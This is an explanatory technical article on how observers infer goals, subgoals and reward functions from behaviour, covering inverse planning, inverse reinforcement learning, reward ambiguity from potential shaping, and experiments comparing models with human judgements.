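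To compare the program with people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored the overlap between the two sets of guesses from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The combined program scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and word completion alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The overlap between two halves of the human group was 0.44. The version that tracked only two guesses at a time matched people best. Like people, it was sometimes slow to abandon a wrong word suggested by the first few moves.

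The differences between the programs are modest, and the exclusions could favour the theory. The researchers left out 139 of the 800 sets of responses because people had added guesses without ever removing any. They treated this as a failure to follow the instructions, which may be right, but a person who keeps a guess like "pink" after the agent has buried the P isn't filtering guesses by inverse planning. The theory has stronger support from the remaining people, who did clearly better than word completion alone on puzzles where some obvious completions would have been irrational.

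The method also relies on knowledge of which subgoals usually go together. A table of letter sequences is enough for English words, but for a kitchen, the researchers suggest extracting this knowledge from language models.

### What the calculation costs

The work for exact inference grows in proportion to $G \times B \times T$, where $G$ is the number of goals, $T$ is the number of steps, and $B$ is the maximum number of search operations per plan update. With 800 words as goals, 10 steps, and the 100 operations per update that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed, exact inference takes 800,000 operations. Tracking two words and proposing two more at each step takes fewer than 13,000, even if the program checks every new word against all the earlier moves.

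The planner method needs two plans per goal, so choosing among 20 words means solving 40 planning problems. In the 2010 tests, a planner that guaranteed optimal plans took between 20 and 35 minutes per case. It always ranked the right word first or joint first, although an average of six words tied for first when only a tenth of the actions were visible. A planner that accepted the first plan it found took under a minute, but it never put the right word in first place with a tenth of the actions visible, and did so in only 73% of cases with all of them visible. This faster planner did much better on package-delivery problems, where it took less than ten seconds and was always right once it had seen half the actions.

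No known planning method is fast in every case, and Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, note that recognising goals with a planner is no easier. A faster alternative uses *landmarks*, actions that every plan for a goal must include. Anyone making tea, for example, has to heat water. The program approximates each goal's landmarks once, in advance, and then picks the goal for which it has observed the largest share of landmarks. However, this method ignores how efficiently the agent moves between landmarks.

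Gusmão and colleagues tested whether language models could also infer goals from a written description of the problem. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely.

| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

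GPT-OSS-20B, a small, freely downloadable OpenAI model, seems to do best when there is little evidence. But with a tenth of the actions, it named nearly five goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, so it had more chances to be right. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, apparently because its answers were based on what people usually do and very little on what this agent had done. The prompt also asked for scores before explanations, which may have put some models at a disadvantage.

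Another way to save time is to do the difficult computation during training. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) describes a learner that scores a whole trajectory by the reward it collects for each goal, compared with what trajectories in general would collect. The second quantity is very hard to calculate, so the researchers trained a model to estimate the probabilities of the goals directly from a trajectory. The trained model produces estimates quickly, but they may be less reliable for behaviour unlike its training examples.

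### When the agent is wrong about the world

A sensible person can look irrational, or appear to want something else, if they have a false belief. Suppose the plates are in the left cupboard, the mugs are in the right one, and someone goes left. If walking the wrong way lowers the reward by 2 and $\beta = 1$, an observer who starts from even odds assigns a probability of 0.88 to the person wanting a plate. But if somebody moved the mugs from the left cupboard earlier and the person didn't notice, they may want a mug.

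The observer then has to consider beliefs as well as goals. If $b$ is what the agent believes, the likelihood of an action becomes

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \sum_b P(b \mid s)\, P(a \mid g, b).$$

If there is an even chance the person missed the change, someone who wants a mug goes left with probability $0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.5$. The probability that a person who goes left wants a plate then falls to 0.64. If the observer knows the person missed the change, going left is no evidence of whether they want a plate or a mug.

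Baker and colleagues avoided this complication by assuming that the alien could see the whole maze. Planning under uncertainty is much harder than planning with full information, because an agent may act just to learn something, such as opening a cupboard to see what's inside. An observer has to solve that harder problem for every goal. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner extended their method to agents that see only part of the state and whose actions have uncertain results. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't observe the state directly.) They assumed that the agent and the observer share the same model of the situation, apart from the goal. The method therefore covers someone who doesn't know where the mugs are, but not someone who is sure the mugs are in a cupboard where they aren't, if the observer assumes that person isn't mistaken.

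When a robot learns from demonstrations, it may be easier to prevent the demonstrator from having false beliefs than to infer those beliefs. A demonstrator who has just looked through the kitchen is unlikely to search the wrong cupboard for a mug. Nobody can prepare people this way in recordings of ordinary life. If someone in a recording checks the left cupboard by mistake before finding the mug elsewhere, a robot that ignores beliefs could learn that fetching a mug involves visiting the left cupboard first.

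### Adding a body and gravity

Most of these experiments treat the agent as a point that moves between squares, which can misrepresent how hard a route is for the agent. A person in a wheelchair who goes round a flight of steps is taking the easiest route, but an observer who assumes they can climb the steps sees a detour and looks for a reason. A robot therefore has to consider the demonstrator's physical abilities when it infers the goal, and its own when it plans how to reach it.

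Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, built a model called GenEA that includes bodies and physics. It works on three levels. It first chooses symbolic steps, such as picking up a block with the left hand, and then computes the hand's path, with some noise in where the movement ends. Finally, a physics simulation like those in video games predicts what happens to the objects. As in noisy rationality, the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost, which here is the total kinetic energy of the movements.

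Physics can change which plan takes the least effort. In one of their examples, taking a red block out from under some others lets those blocks drop into their final positions, so the person only has to pick up the red block and put it in place. An ordinary *task-and-motion planner*, which chooses symbolic steps and the movements to carry them out, doesn't predict that the blocks will fall, so an observer using one would have trouble explaining why the person pulled out the red block first.

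In the first of several experiments, 60 people judged which structure someone was building in some trials and which action the builder would take in others. GenEA matched their judgements better than the task-and-motion planner, ChatGPT 5.0 (which can interpret images), or simple rules based on the distance between the blocks' starting and final positions. It still matched them best when the researchers measured cost in other ways. This is good evidence that people take gravity into account when they interpret what others do with blocks. The comparison with ChatGPT is weaker evidence that a learner needs an explicit model of the body, because it covers only one model that can interpret images. GenEA also had information that a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have, since the researchers supplied its list of possible actions and the position and mass of every object.

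## Inferring a reward function, and what behaviour leaves undetermined

Unlike a named goal, a reward function can express trade-offs and partial success, but it is hard to write by hand. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even putting a peg in a hole takes some thought to express as a reward if the robot has only camera images. The function can instead be inferred from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this function improved route quality by 16% to 24%. A list of goals would have been little use here, because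 a traveller's destination doesn't show which route they prefer.

### An answer that fits everything

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a Markov decision process whose reward function is unknown. The observer knows the states, the actions, what each action leads to and the discount factor $\gamma$, and has a set of demonstrations. The task is to find a reward function $r$ under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal.

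*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. That set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because under it every policy earns the same total reward and is therefore optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions like this silly, but they satisfy the definition.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest possible margin. This excludes the zero function, which gives no margin. The method works less well for real people, who may take one route on Monday and another on Tuesday, because neither route is then clearly better than the other.

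### Learning from how often people do things

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced the single best policy with a probability for every trajectory. Each trajectory $\tau$ has a list of features $f(\tau)$, such as how many seconds it takes and how many times the person crosses a step. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$, and the observer has to find the weights $\theta$.

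Let $\bar f$ be the average of the features across the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories have this average. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, which spreads the probability as evenly as the averages allow. It therefore adds no preference that the demonstrations don't require. To find it, set to zero the derivative of

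$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \bar f\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big),$$

where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are the multipliers that enforce the averages and make the probabilities add up to one. The derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ is $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \mu$, so

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')}.$$

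The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. This is the noisy rationality model applied to whole trajectories, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights.

The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstration is $\theta\cdot\bar f - \log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the average of the features that the model itself predicts. The gradient is therefore

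$$\bar f - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f],$$

the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the demonstrator crosses the step less often than the model predicts, the weight on crossing it goes down. Learning stops when the two averages match. The zero function no longer fits everything, because it predicts that all trajectories are equally likely.

Suppose someone carries soup to a table by one of two routes. The short route crosses a step, and the long one avoids it but takes four seconds longer. If the person takes the long route 80% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 4, so the rewards differ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The program starts with a difference of zero and predicts a 50% chance of the long route, so the gradient is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. If it adds the whole gradient to the difference, its next prediction is 57%. It then adds a further 0.23, and continues this way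 as the difference approaches 1.39.

That number combines the value of avoiding the step with the penalty for four extra seconds. The observer needs to see another choice to separate them. Suppose two level routes elsewhere in the house also differ by four seconds, and the person takes the quicker one 73% of the time. The penalty for four seconds is then $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1, so avoiding the step is worth about 2.39, or nearly ten seconds of walking. A slow robot whose detour would take twenty extra seconds should therefore cross the step, provided it is no more likely than the person to spill.

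The formula needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. Ziebart and colleagues' original model multiplies the exponential of the reward by the probability of each outcome, which makes the modelled person too fond of gambling. Take a choice between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of +4 or −4. The gamble gets a weight of $0.5e^4 + 0.5e^{-4}$, or 27.3, and the certain reward gets $e^1$, or 2.7. The model thus predicts that people take the gamble ten times as often, although it is worth less on average. In 2010, Ziebart and others corrected this by maximising only the randomness of the person's choices and leaving out the randomness of the world. The result is three equations:

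$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including what follows, and $V(s)$ is a smoothed version of the best $Q$ available in that state. The corrected model predicts that people take the gamble 27% of the time.

Economists had been using the same equations since the 1980s to study decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. In their version, people always choose the best option, but influences the observer can't see change each option's value from one occasion to the next. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two versions predict exactly the same behaviour. Somebody who takes the short route one time in five may be careless, or may take it only when the bowl is half empty. An observer who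 hasn't recorded how full the bowl is can't tell these apart from any number of demonstrations, although a robot should copy only the second habit.

### Matching behaviour without finding a goal

Maximum-entropy IRL is slow because it has to compute a new policy every time the weights change. The classic version also has to be given a model of what each action leads to. Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (2016) avoids the need for this model by training two networks against each other. One, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the demonstrator's states and actions from the learner's. The other, the learner's policy, is rewarded when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's.

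Let $d_E(s,a)$ and $d_\pi(s,a)$ be how often the demonstrator and the learner take action $a$ in state $s$. An ideal discriminator gives the probability $d_E/(d_E+d_\pi)$ that the demonstrator produced a given example. In the version that Burnwal and colleagues describe, the learner's reward is then

$$r(s,a) = \log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)}.$$

This reward depends on what the learner currently does. Suppose each soup route is a single action and the learner starts by taking the two equally often. The long route earns $\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47, and the short one earns $\ln(0.2/0.5)$, or −0.92, so the learner takes the long route more. If it overshoots and takes the long route 90% of the time, the rewards become −0.12 and 0.69, and the short route now has the higher reward. At exactly 80%, both rewards are zero, so completely successful training leaves the learner with a zero reward function,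 which fits any behaviour.

The policy may still be a good imitation. The discriminator compares the states the learner actually visits with the expert's, so it penalises drift, which behavioural cloning doesn't. But the reward can't guide a robot in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The policy trained with Ho and Ermon's method failed completely. A different adversarial method, designed to produce a reward that transfers, allowed the robot to learn to crawl.

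### Moving reward from one step to another

Even a reward function that fits perfectly and stays fixed may be the wrong one. Suppose a person can move a bowl from the table straight to the stove, which requires stretching, or put it down on the counter first. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The table below gives two reward functions for this scene.

| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
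|---|---|---|
| Table straight to stove | 8 | 8 |
| Table to counter | 0 | 18 |
| Counter to stove | 10 | −10 |
| Total for the direct route | 8 | 8 |
| Total for the route by the counter | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Under reward A, the person wants the bowl on the stove. Under reward B, they love putting bowls on the counter and hate moving them from there to the stove. Both rewards give the same totals, so under either one the person goes by the counter, and a noisily rational person does so 73% of the time.

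Reward B comes from reward A by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for the states where the task ends, and set

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is 20 for the counter and zero elsewhere. Over a whole trajectory, the bonus for arriving in each state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later. Only the penalty for leaving the starting state, $-\Phi(s_0)$, remains, and it is the same for every route. Kang gives a similar proof for noisy behaviour. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, and the probability of an action depends only on differences between these values.

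The choice between A and B matters once the robot leaves the original kitchen. Suppose the new kitchen has a deep sink where the counter was, and the robot can't get a bowl back out of it. Under reward A, moving the bowl towards the sink is worth 0 and lifting it straight to the stove is worth 8. If the robot has learned reward B as a value for each action, moving the bowl towards the sink is still worth 18, because that value includes a bonus for reaching the old counter. The robot therefore drops the bowl in the sink.

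This resembles the cracker box problem. The demonstrations show that the person went by the counter, but not whether going by it was the goal or a way to reach another goal.

### How much a complete policy leaves open

More demonstrations don't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact probability for every action in every state, and ask which reward functions would produce it. Taking the logarithm of the last of the three equations above and rearranging gives

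$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The policy doesn't determine $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of $V$ in each state, the formula gives exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 100 remain free.

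One choice is $V = 0$ everywhere, which gives $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s)$. This function rewards the robot for doing what the demonstrator usually does. It fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but contains no more information than a cloned policy.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general states and actions, such as positions and joint angles. The observer can still identify the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to its values in situations that never arise.

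Another approach, taken in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025), is to pick the simplest reward function that fits, such as a *sparse* one, which is zero nearly everywhere. Sparsity is a reasonable guess for many tasks, but it doesn't determine the reward function in the example of the counter. Three functions that a robot would treat as different goals fit equally well, each with only one non-zero number: 1 for moving the bowl to the counter, 1.11 for moving it from the counter to the stove, or −1 for lifting it directly.

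### Adding information that behaviour doesn't contain

Economists usually fix the free numbers by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. For the bus engines, this action is replacing the engine, which has a known price. If the known action $a_s$ has a reward of zero, the equation for $r$ becomes

$$V(s) = -\log\pi(a_s\mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

Only $V$ is unknown here, and because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the equation has exactly one solution. The rewards of all the other actions then follow.

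Kang calls this assumption a "normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, but Rawat and Rust's point matters more when a robot has to work somewhere new. Suppose an observer knows that the direct lift is worth 8, but wrongly assumes that moving the bowl from the counter to the stove is worth nothing. The observer then infers that moving it to the counter is worth 9. These values fit the demonstrations perfectly, but if the robot acts on them, the bowl still ends up in the sink.

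Sometimes there is good reason to think that an action has a particular value. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, who could stop at any point, in which stopping was assumed to be worth zero. Household tasks rarely include an action whose value is so easy to set, because even standing still has a negative value if the soup is getting cold.

The observer can also watch people who share a reward function but differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose each person chooses between eating a biscuit and making toast. Let $x$ be the immediate reward for putting bread in the toaster minus the reward for the biscuit, and let $y$ be the reward for eating the toast one step later. The log-odds of making toast are $x + \gamma y$. A patient person with $\gamma = 0.9$ makes toast 85% of the time, which gives $x + 0.9y = 1.7$. That equation alone fits someone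 who loves toast, but also someone who enjoys using the toaster and doesn't care about eating the toast ($x = 1.7$, $y = 0$). If an impatient person with $\gamma = 0.5$ makes toast 62% of the time, then $x + 0.5y = 0.5$. Together, the equations give $y = 3$ and $x = -1$.

Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, are typically enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. However, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a second environment doesn't resolve the ambiguity if shaping the reward differently in the two environments can produce the same function. For example, repainting a kitchen doesn't help, because actions still have the same effects there.

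The method also magnifies errors when the two discount factors are close. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in one of the log-odds changes the estimate of $y$ by 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.85, it changes the estimate by 2. The method also assumes that the people being observed want the same things and that the observer knows how patient each of them is, which is easier to arrange for simulated agents than for people.

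A more automatic approach is the adversarial method that let the damaged robot crawl. Its discriminator uses a score of the form $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, in the hope that $h$ will absorb any shaping and leave the true reward in $g$. Kang shows that this works under four conditions:

- the true reward depends only on the state, not on the action;
- every action has a predictable result;
- the possible transitions link the states together closely enough;
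- training reaches its exact optimum.

If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return. Under ideal training but without the other conditions, the score for a predictable world equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the same uninformative reward as before. A kitchen task easily violates the first two conditions, since movements take effort and grasps sometimes slip.

A robot doesn't always need to remove the ambiguity, because every reward function that fits may give the same prediction. If a footstool adds 2 to the reward for the direct lift, for example, the lift's total rises to 10 under both A and B, so both predict that the person will now prefer it to going by the counter. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 on which predictions are safe in this sense. Roughly, this prediction was safe because the footstool changed a reward by a known amount without changing the results of the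 actions, whereas replacing the counter with a sink did change them.

### Asking the demonstrator

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what an observer could learn from unlimited amounts of different kinds of data. A perfect demonstrator is less informative than a noisy one, because a perfect demonstrator takes the best route whether it is better by 1 or by 100. From the noisy soup carrier's 80%, the observer can infer a difference of 1.39, but only by assuming exactly the right kind of noise.

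They also found an ambiguity unrelated to shaping. Suppose someone tosses a spoon towards the sink and it goes in half the time. If the toss is worth 5 on average, going in could be worth 10 and missing 0, or the other way round. For a robot that gets the spoon in 90% of the time, the toss is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, and the outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, the demonstrations are compatible with any average reward for the action there.

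An observer can remove some of these ambiguities by asking questions. A common method is to show a person two recordings and ask which is better. Comparing complete performances from the same start can't distinguish reward A from reward B in the bowl example, because the totals are the same. Comparing fragments can distinguish them, for example by asking whether the person would rather see the bowl left on the counter or lifted straight to the stove. Under reward A the counter is worth 0 and the stove 8, while under reward B the counter is worth 18. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments would determine the reward of every possible transition.

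That result assumes enough repeated answers to estimate how often the person prefers each fragment, and the right model of their mistakes. People may also find it hard to judge a fragment without imagining what comes next. If someone likes the clip of a bowl on the counter because they assume it will soon be on the stove, their answer doesn't show whether they value the bowl being on the counter or only what they expect to follow, which is the ambiguity the question was meant to remove. Still, the robot would learn more from one clear answer about the counter than from a thousand more demonstrations in the same kitchen.

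### Preference or mistake

All these methods assume some link between what people want and what they do. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't establish that link. A person's actions depend on a reward function and a *planner*, whatever process turns the reward into actions. The observer sees only the combined result.

In the soup example, the observer learns that $\beta$ times the difference in reward is 1.39. If $\beta = 1$, the person prefers the long route by 1.39, and if $\beta = 2$, they prefer it by 0.69. If $\beta = -1$, the person prefers the short route by 1.39 but tends to choose what they like less. The person might also have no preference, and just a habit of taking the long route four times in five.

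Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't settle what their reward function is, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. For example, the sensible explanation might be that the person chooses the best actions according to some reward. An absurd one is that they choose the worst actions according to the same reward with its sign reversed, which takes hardly any longer to describe. Both explanations predict the same actions in every environment, so observing the person in a second environment doesn't help. Asking them questions doesn't help either, because answers are also behaviour and both explanations predict the same ones.

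This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out using other evidence. It shows that an observer needs at least one assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour, and "people usually try to get what they want" is a good one. Ordinary mistakes are harder to interpret. The soup carrier clearly doesn't want to spill, but they may take the long route from habit and be happy for a robot to take the short one.

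Some wrong assumptions about the demonstrator do no harm. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred difference in reward is twice as large as it should be, but a robot that maximises this reward still makes the same choices. The error matters if the robot adds up the rewards of two people in a household, because the more consistent person will count for more.

Other wrong assumptions are more damaging. Suppose there is a third route to the table, through a door that the soup carrier doesn't know about. An observer who assumes the carrier knows all three routes sees no use of the door in 100 trips. Even one use would have put that route's reward $\ln(0.2/0.01)$, or about 3, below the short route's, so the observer concludes that the carrier dislikes it at least that much. After 1,000 trips without the door, the inferred gap is at least 5.3, so more data makes the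 observer more confident in a dislike that doesn't exist.

Mistakes about patience have a similar effect. If an observer correctly assumes that $x = -1$ in the toast example but mistakes the impatient person for a patient one, the observer estimates the reward for eating toast as 1.67 instead of 3. The standard model also assumes that the reward stays the same throughout a demonstration. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) drop this assumption in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*.

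*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) work out exactly which errors the common models of a demonstrator can tolerate. The later paper concludes that neither ambiguity nor wrong models can realistically be eliminated, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

An observer can learn how people behave when their reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers reasonably assumed that a server wants to win the game, then used the players' choices to infer the players' beliefs about serving in different directions. A robot's designers could do something similar by giving people kitchen tasks with a stated aim, recording what they overlook or do from habit, and using those records to interpret demonstrations whose aim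 is unknown. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistake in the tasks and the demonstrations.

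## Inferring subgoals and the moments when the goal changes

A person who clears a path, carries a bowl to the stove and then fetches a spoon pursues several goals in one recording. Standard IRL fits a single reward function to the whole recording, which works badly when the goals conflict. For example, someone who walks to the fridge and back crosses each part of the floor once in each direction. A single policy fitted to those steps moves toward or away from the fridge with equal probability, so it describes neither trip.

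A better learner would find both the subgoals and the moments when the person moves from one to the next. Each is fairly easy to find once the other is known. If the learner knows that the person wanted a clear path and then the bowl on the stove, it can tell that the first step ends when the path becomes clear. If it knows where each step begins and ends, it can run inverse planning or IRL on each step separately. Usually it knows neither, and a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other. For example, a learner that puts the boundary too late will count the first movements towards the stove as evidence about the box.

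### A detour in a corridor

Suppose an agent's final goal is at the right end of a corridor. The agent first goes left, then turns around and walks to the goal. It may have gone left by mistake, or it may have had a subgoal at the place where it turned.

Under noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ and a cost of 1 per step, a step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the total cost, as in the earlier grid example. Each leftward step therefore favours a subgoal at the turning point by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. After the turn, both explanations predict steps to the right equally well.

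Suppose also that agents in this corridor have a subgoal only 5% of the time, and that it is equally likely to be at any of 20 places. After $n$ leftward steps, the odds for a subgoal at the turning point, compared with no subgoal, are

$$\frac{0.05/20}{0.95}\, e^{2n}.$$

That gives odds of 0.14 after two steps, 1.06 after three and 7.8 after four, so a detour is probably a mistake only if it is short. The odds also depend on the assumptions. If half of all agents had a subgoal, two steps would give odds of 2.7, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it would take four steps to reach 0.14.

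A short detour seen repeatedly can give as much evidence as a longer one seen once. Two demonstrations with the same two-step detour also give odds of 7.8, provided the agent has the same subgoal both times. A single subgoal at one turning point wouldn't explain two detours that ended at different places.

The boundary remains slightly uncertain even when a subgoal is likely. The agent might have reached its subgoal one step before it turned and then taken one step too many, though this is 7.4 times less likely than a subgoal at the turning point.

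### Solving for both at once

The corridor had at most one subgoal, but in a path of 100 recorded positions, each of the 98 between the first and the last might be a subgoal. That gives $2^{98}$ possible combinations, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. *Dynamic programming* avoids checking them one by one by solving small parts of the problem once and reusing the answers.

Asif and Ziebart, in *Inferring and Learning Subgoal Sequences*, assume that once a person reaches a subgoal, what they do next doesn't depend on how they got there. Let $F(i)$ be the combined probability of all the ways to explain the path up to position $i$ if position $i$ is a subgoal. Then $F(1) = 1$ and

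$$F(i) = \sum_{k<i} F(k)\, P(i \mid k)\, P(x_{k:i} \mid k, i).$$

$P(i \mid k)$ is the prior probability that $i$ is the next subgoal after $k$, and $P(x_{k:i} \mid k,i)$ is the probability that someone going from $k$ to $i$ would take the observed path. $B(i)$ is computed in the same way as $F(i)$, but for the rest of the path, working back from the end. The probability that position $i$ is a subgoal is then $F(i)B(i)/F(T)$, where $T$ is the last position. For 100 positions, the calculation needs only 4,950 pairs of positions.

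Asif and Ziebart applied this to recordings of people walking through a laboratory, including paths that earlier researchers had discarded as anomalous. One person appeared to take a strange route, and the program inferred a subgoal within arm's reach of a garbage can, which is a plausible explanation. It also inferred subgoals near the start and end of that path, which Asif and Ziebart attribute to tracking errors. Nobody asked the walkers what they were doing, so the example doesn't show how often the program is right.

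This calculation is exact, but it requires knowing in advance how people move between subgoals. If the learner has to estimate that too, it can use *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current guess about the goals to compute how likely each goal is at each step. The second refits the goals using those probabilities as weights.

Suppose a mouse in a maze is either going home or looking for water. Under the learner's current guess, a mouse going home turns left at a certain junction 90% of the time, and one looking for water does so 20% of the time. If both goals are equally likely beforehand and the mouse turns left, the probability that it was going home is $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or 0.82. The turn then counts as 0.82 of an example of going home and 0.18 of an example of looking for water. The learner weights every step this way, refits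 both reward functions, and repeats.

EM never makes the recordings less probable, but it can converge to a poor solution. For instance, if both reward functions start out identical and the learner splits every step evenly between them, they stay identical.

*Gibbs sampling* uses random guesses instead. It starts with a guess about every unknown, then redraws them one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the current guesses about the others. In the kitchen, it might redraw the boundary while keeping the subgoals fixed, then redraw a subgoal while keeping the boundary fixed. After thousands of rounds, the learner counts how often each answer came up, which shows how uncertain the answer is. A random draw can also lead the program away from a poor guess, but the method takes a lot of computation.

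### Shopping lists in a warehouse

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, used Gibbs sampling to model how people infer subgoals. In their imaginary warehouse, workers collect items on the way to a destination. Each job has one or more lists of one to three items, and on each trip a worker follows one of the lists. Workers also pick up other items, but only if this adds no steps.

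Twenty-nine people watched eight trips for each of 22 jobs, then judged how many lists each job had and what was on them. The model had to make the same judgments without knowing the number of lists. In each round, it assigns a trip to an existing list with a probability proportional to the product of the number of trips already assigned to that list and how well the list explains the route. For a new list, 0.015 replaces the number of trips. If the other seven trips share a list, the prior odds against starting a new one are about 470 to 1.

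The researchers compared the model with three simpler ones.

| How the model infers the lists | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
| Lets trips share lists | 0.973 |
| Interprets each trip separately | 0.644 |
| Assumes every item on a route was on the list | 0.495 |
| Counts how many routes include each set of items | 0.267 |

In one job, every worker took a detour to pass item 5. People and the full model inferred a list containing only that item, while the simpler models produced more lists than necessary. In another job, nobody took a detour, but people and the full model still identified the two lists, which contained item 1 and item 3. Efficient routes can also reveal subgoals if the learner sees enough of them. If a quarter of the shortest routes pass an item, four workers would all pass it by chance only once in 256 times.

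The correlation of 0.973 partly reflects how easily people and the model could both reject most of the 63 possible lists for each job. The other models had the same advantage, though, and did much worse. A more important limitation is that participants had practised the job and knew that workers didn't take extra steps for extra items, which is almost the same assumption as the model's. The experiment shows that people can combine evidence across trips when they know the agent is efficient, but it doesn't show how they judge an inefficient agent, such as a cook who wanders about.

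Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that fetched items for the workers. After seeing only a few trips, a helper that used the full model did almost as well as one that was given the lists.

### Subgoals that last for a while

Michini and How had already introduced a method in 2012 that infers subgoals without fixing their number in advance. It assigns each recorded action a subgoal, a single state that the action should lead towards, and uses Gibbs sampling to infer both the subgoals and the assignments.

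Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, point out that this method ignores the order of the actions. If a hand wobbles on its way to the stove, the method may assign the wobble to another subgoal, because its prior doesn't favour giving neighbouring actions the same subgoal. It also can't predict which subgoal someone will pursue in a new state, because it models only how common each subgoal was.

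Šošić and colleagues changed the prior so that each action links either to itself or to another action, with links becoming less likely as the time between actions increases. Actions connected by links share a subgoal, so a subgoal tends to last for a while. Another version links nearby states instead, which suits tasks where the person always does the same thing in the same place.

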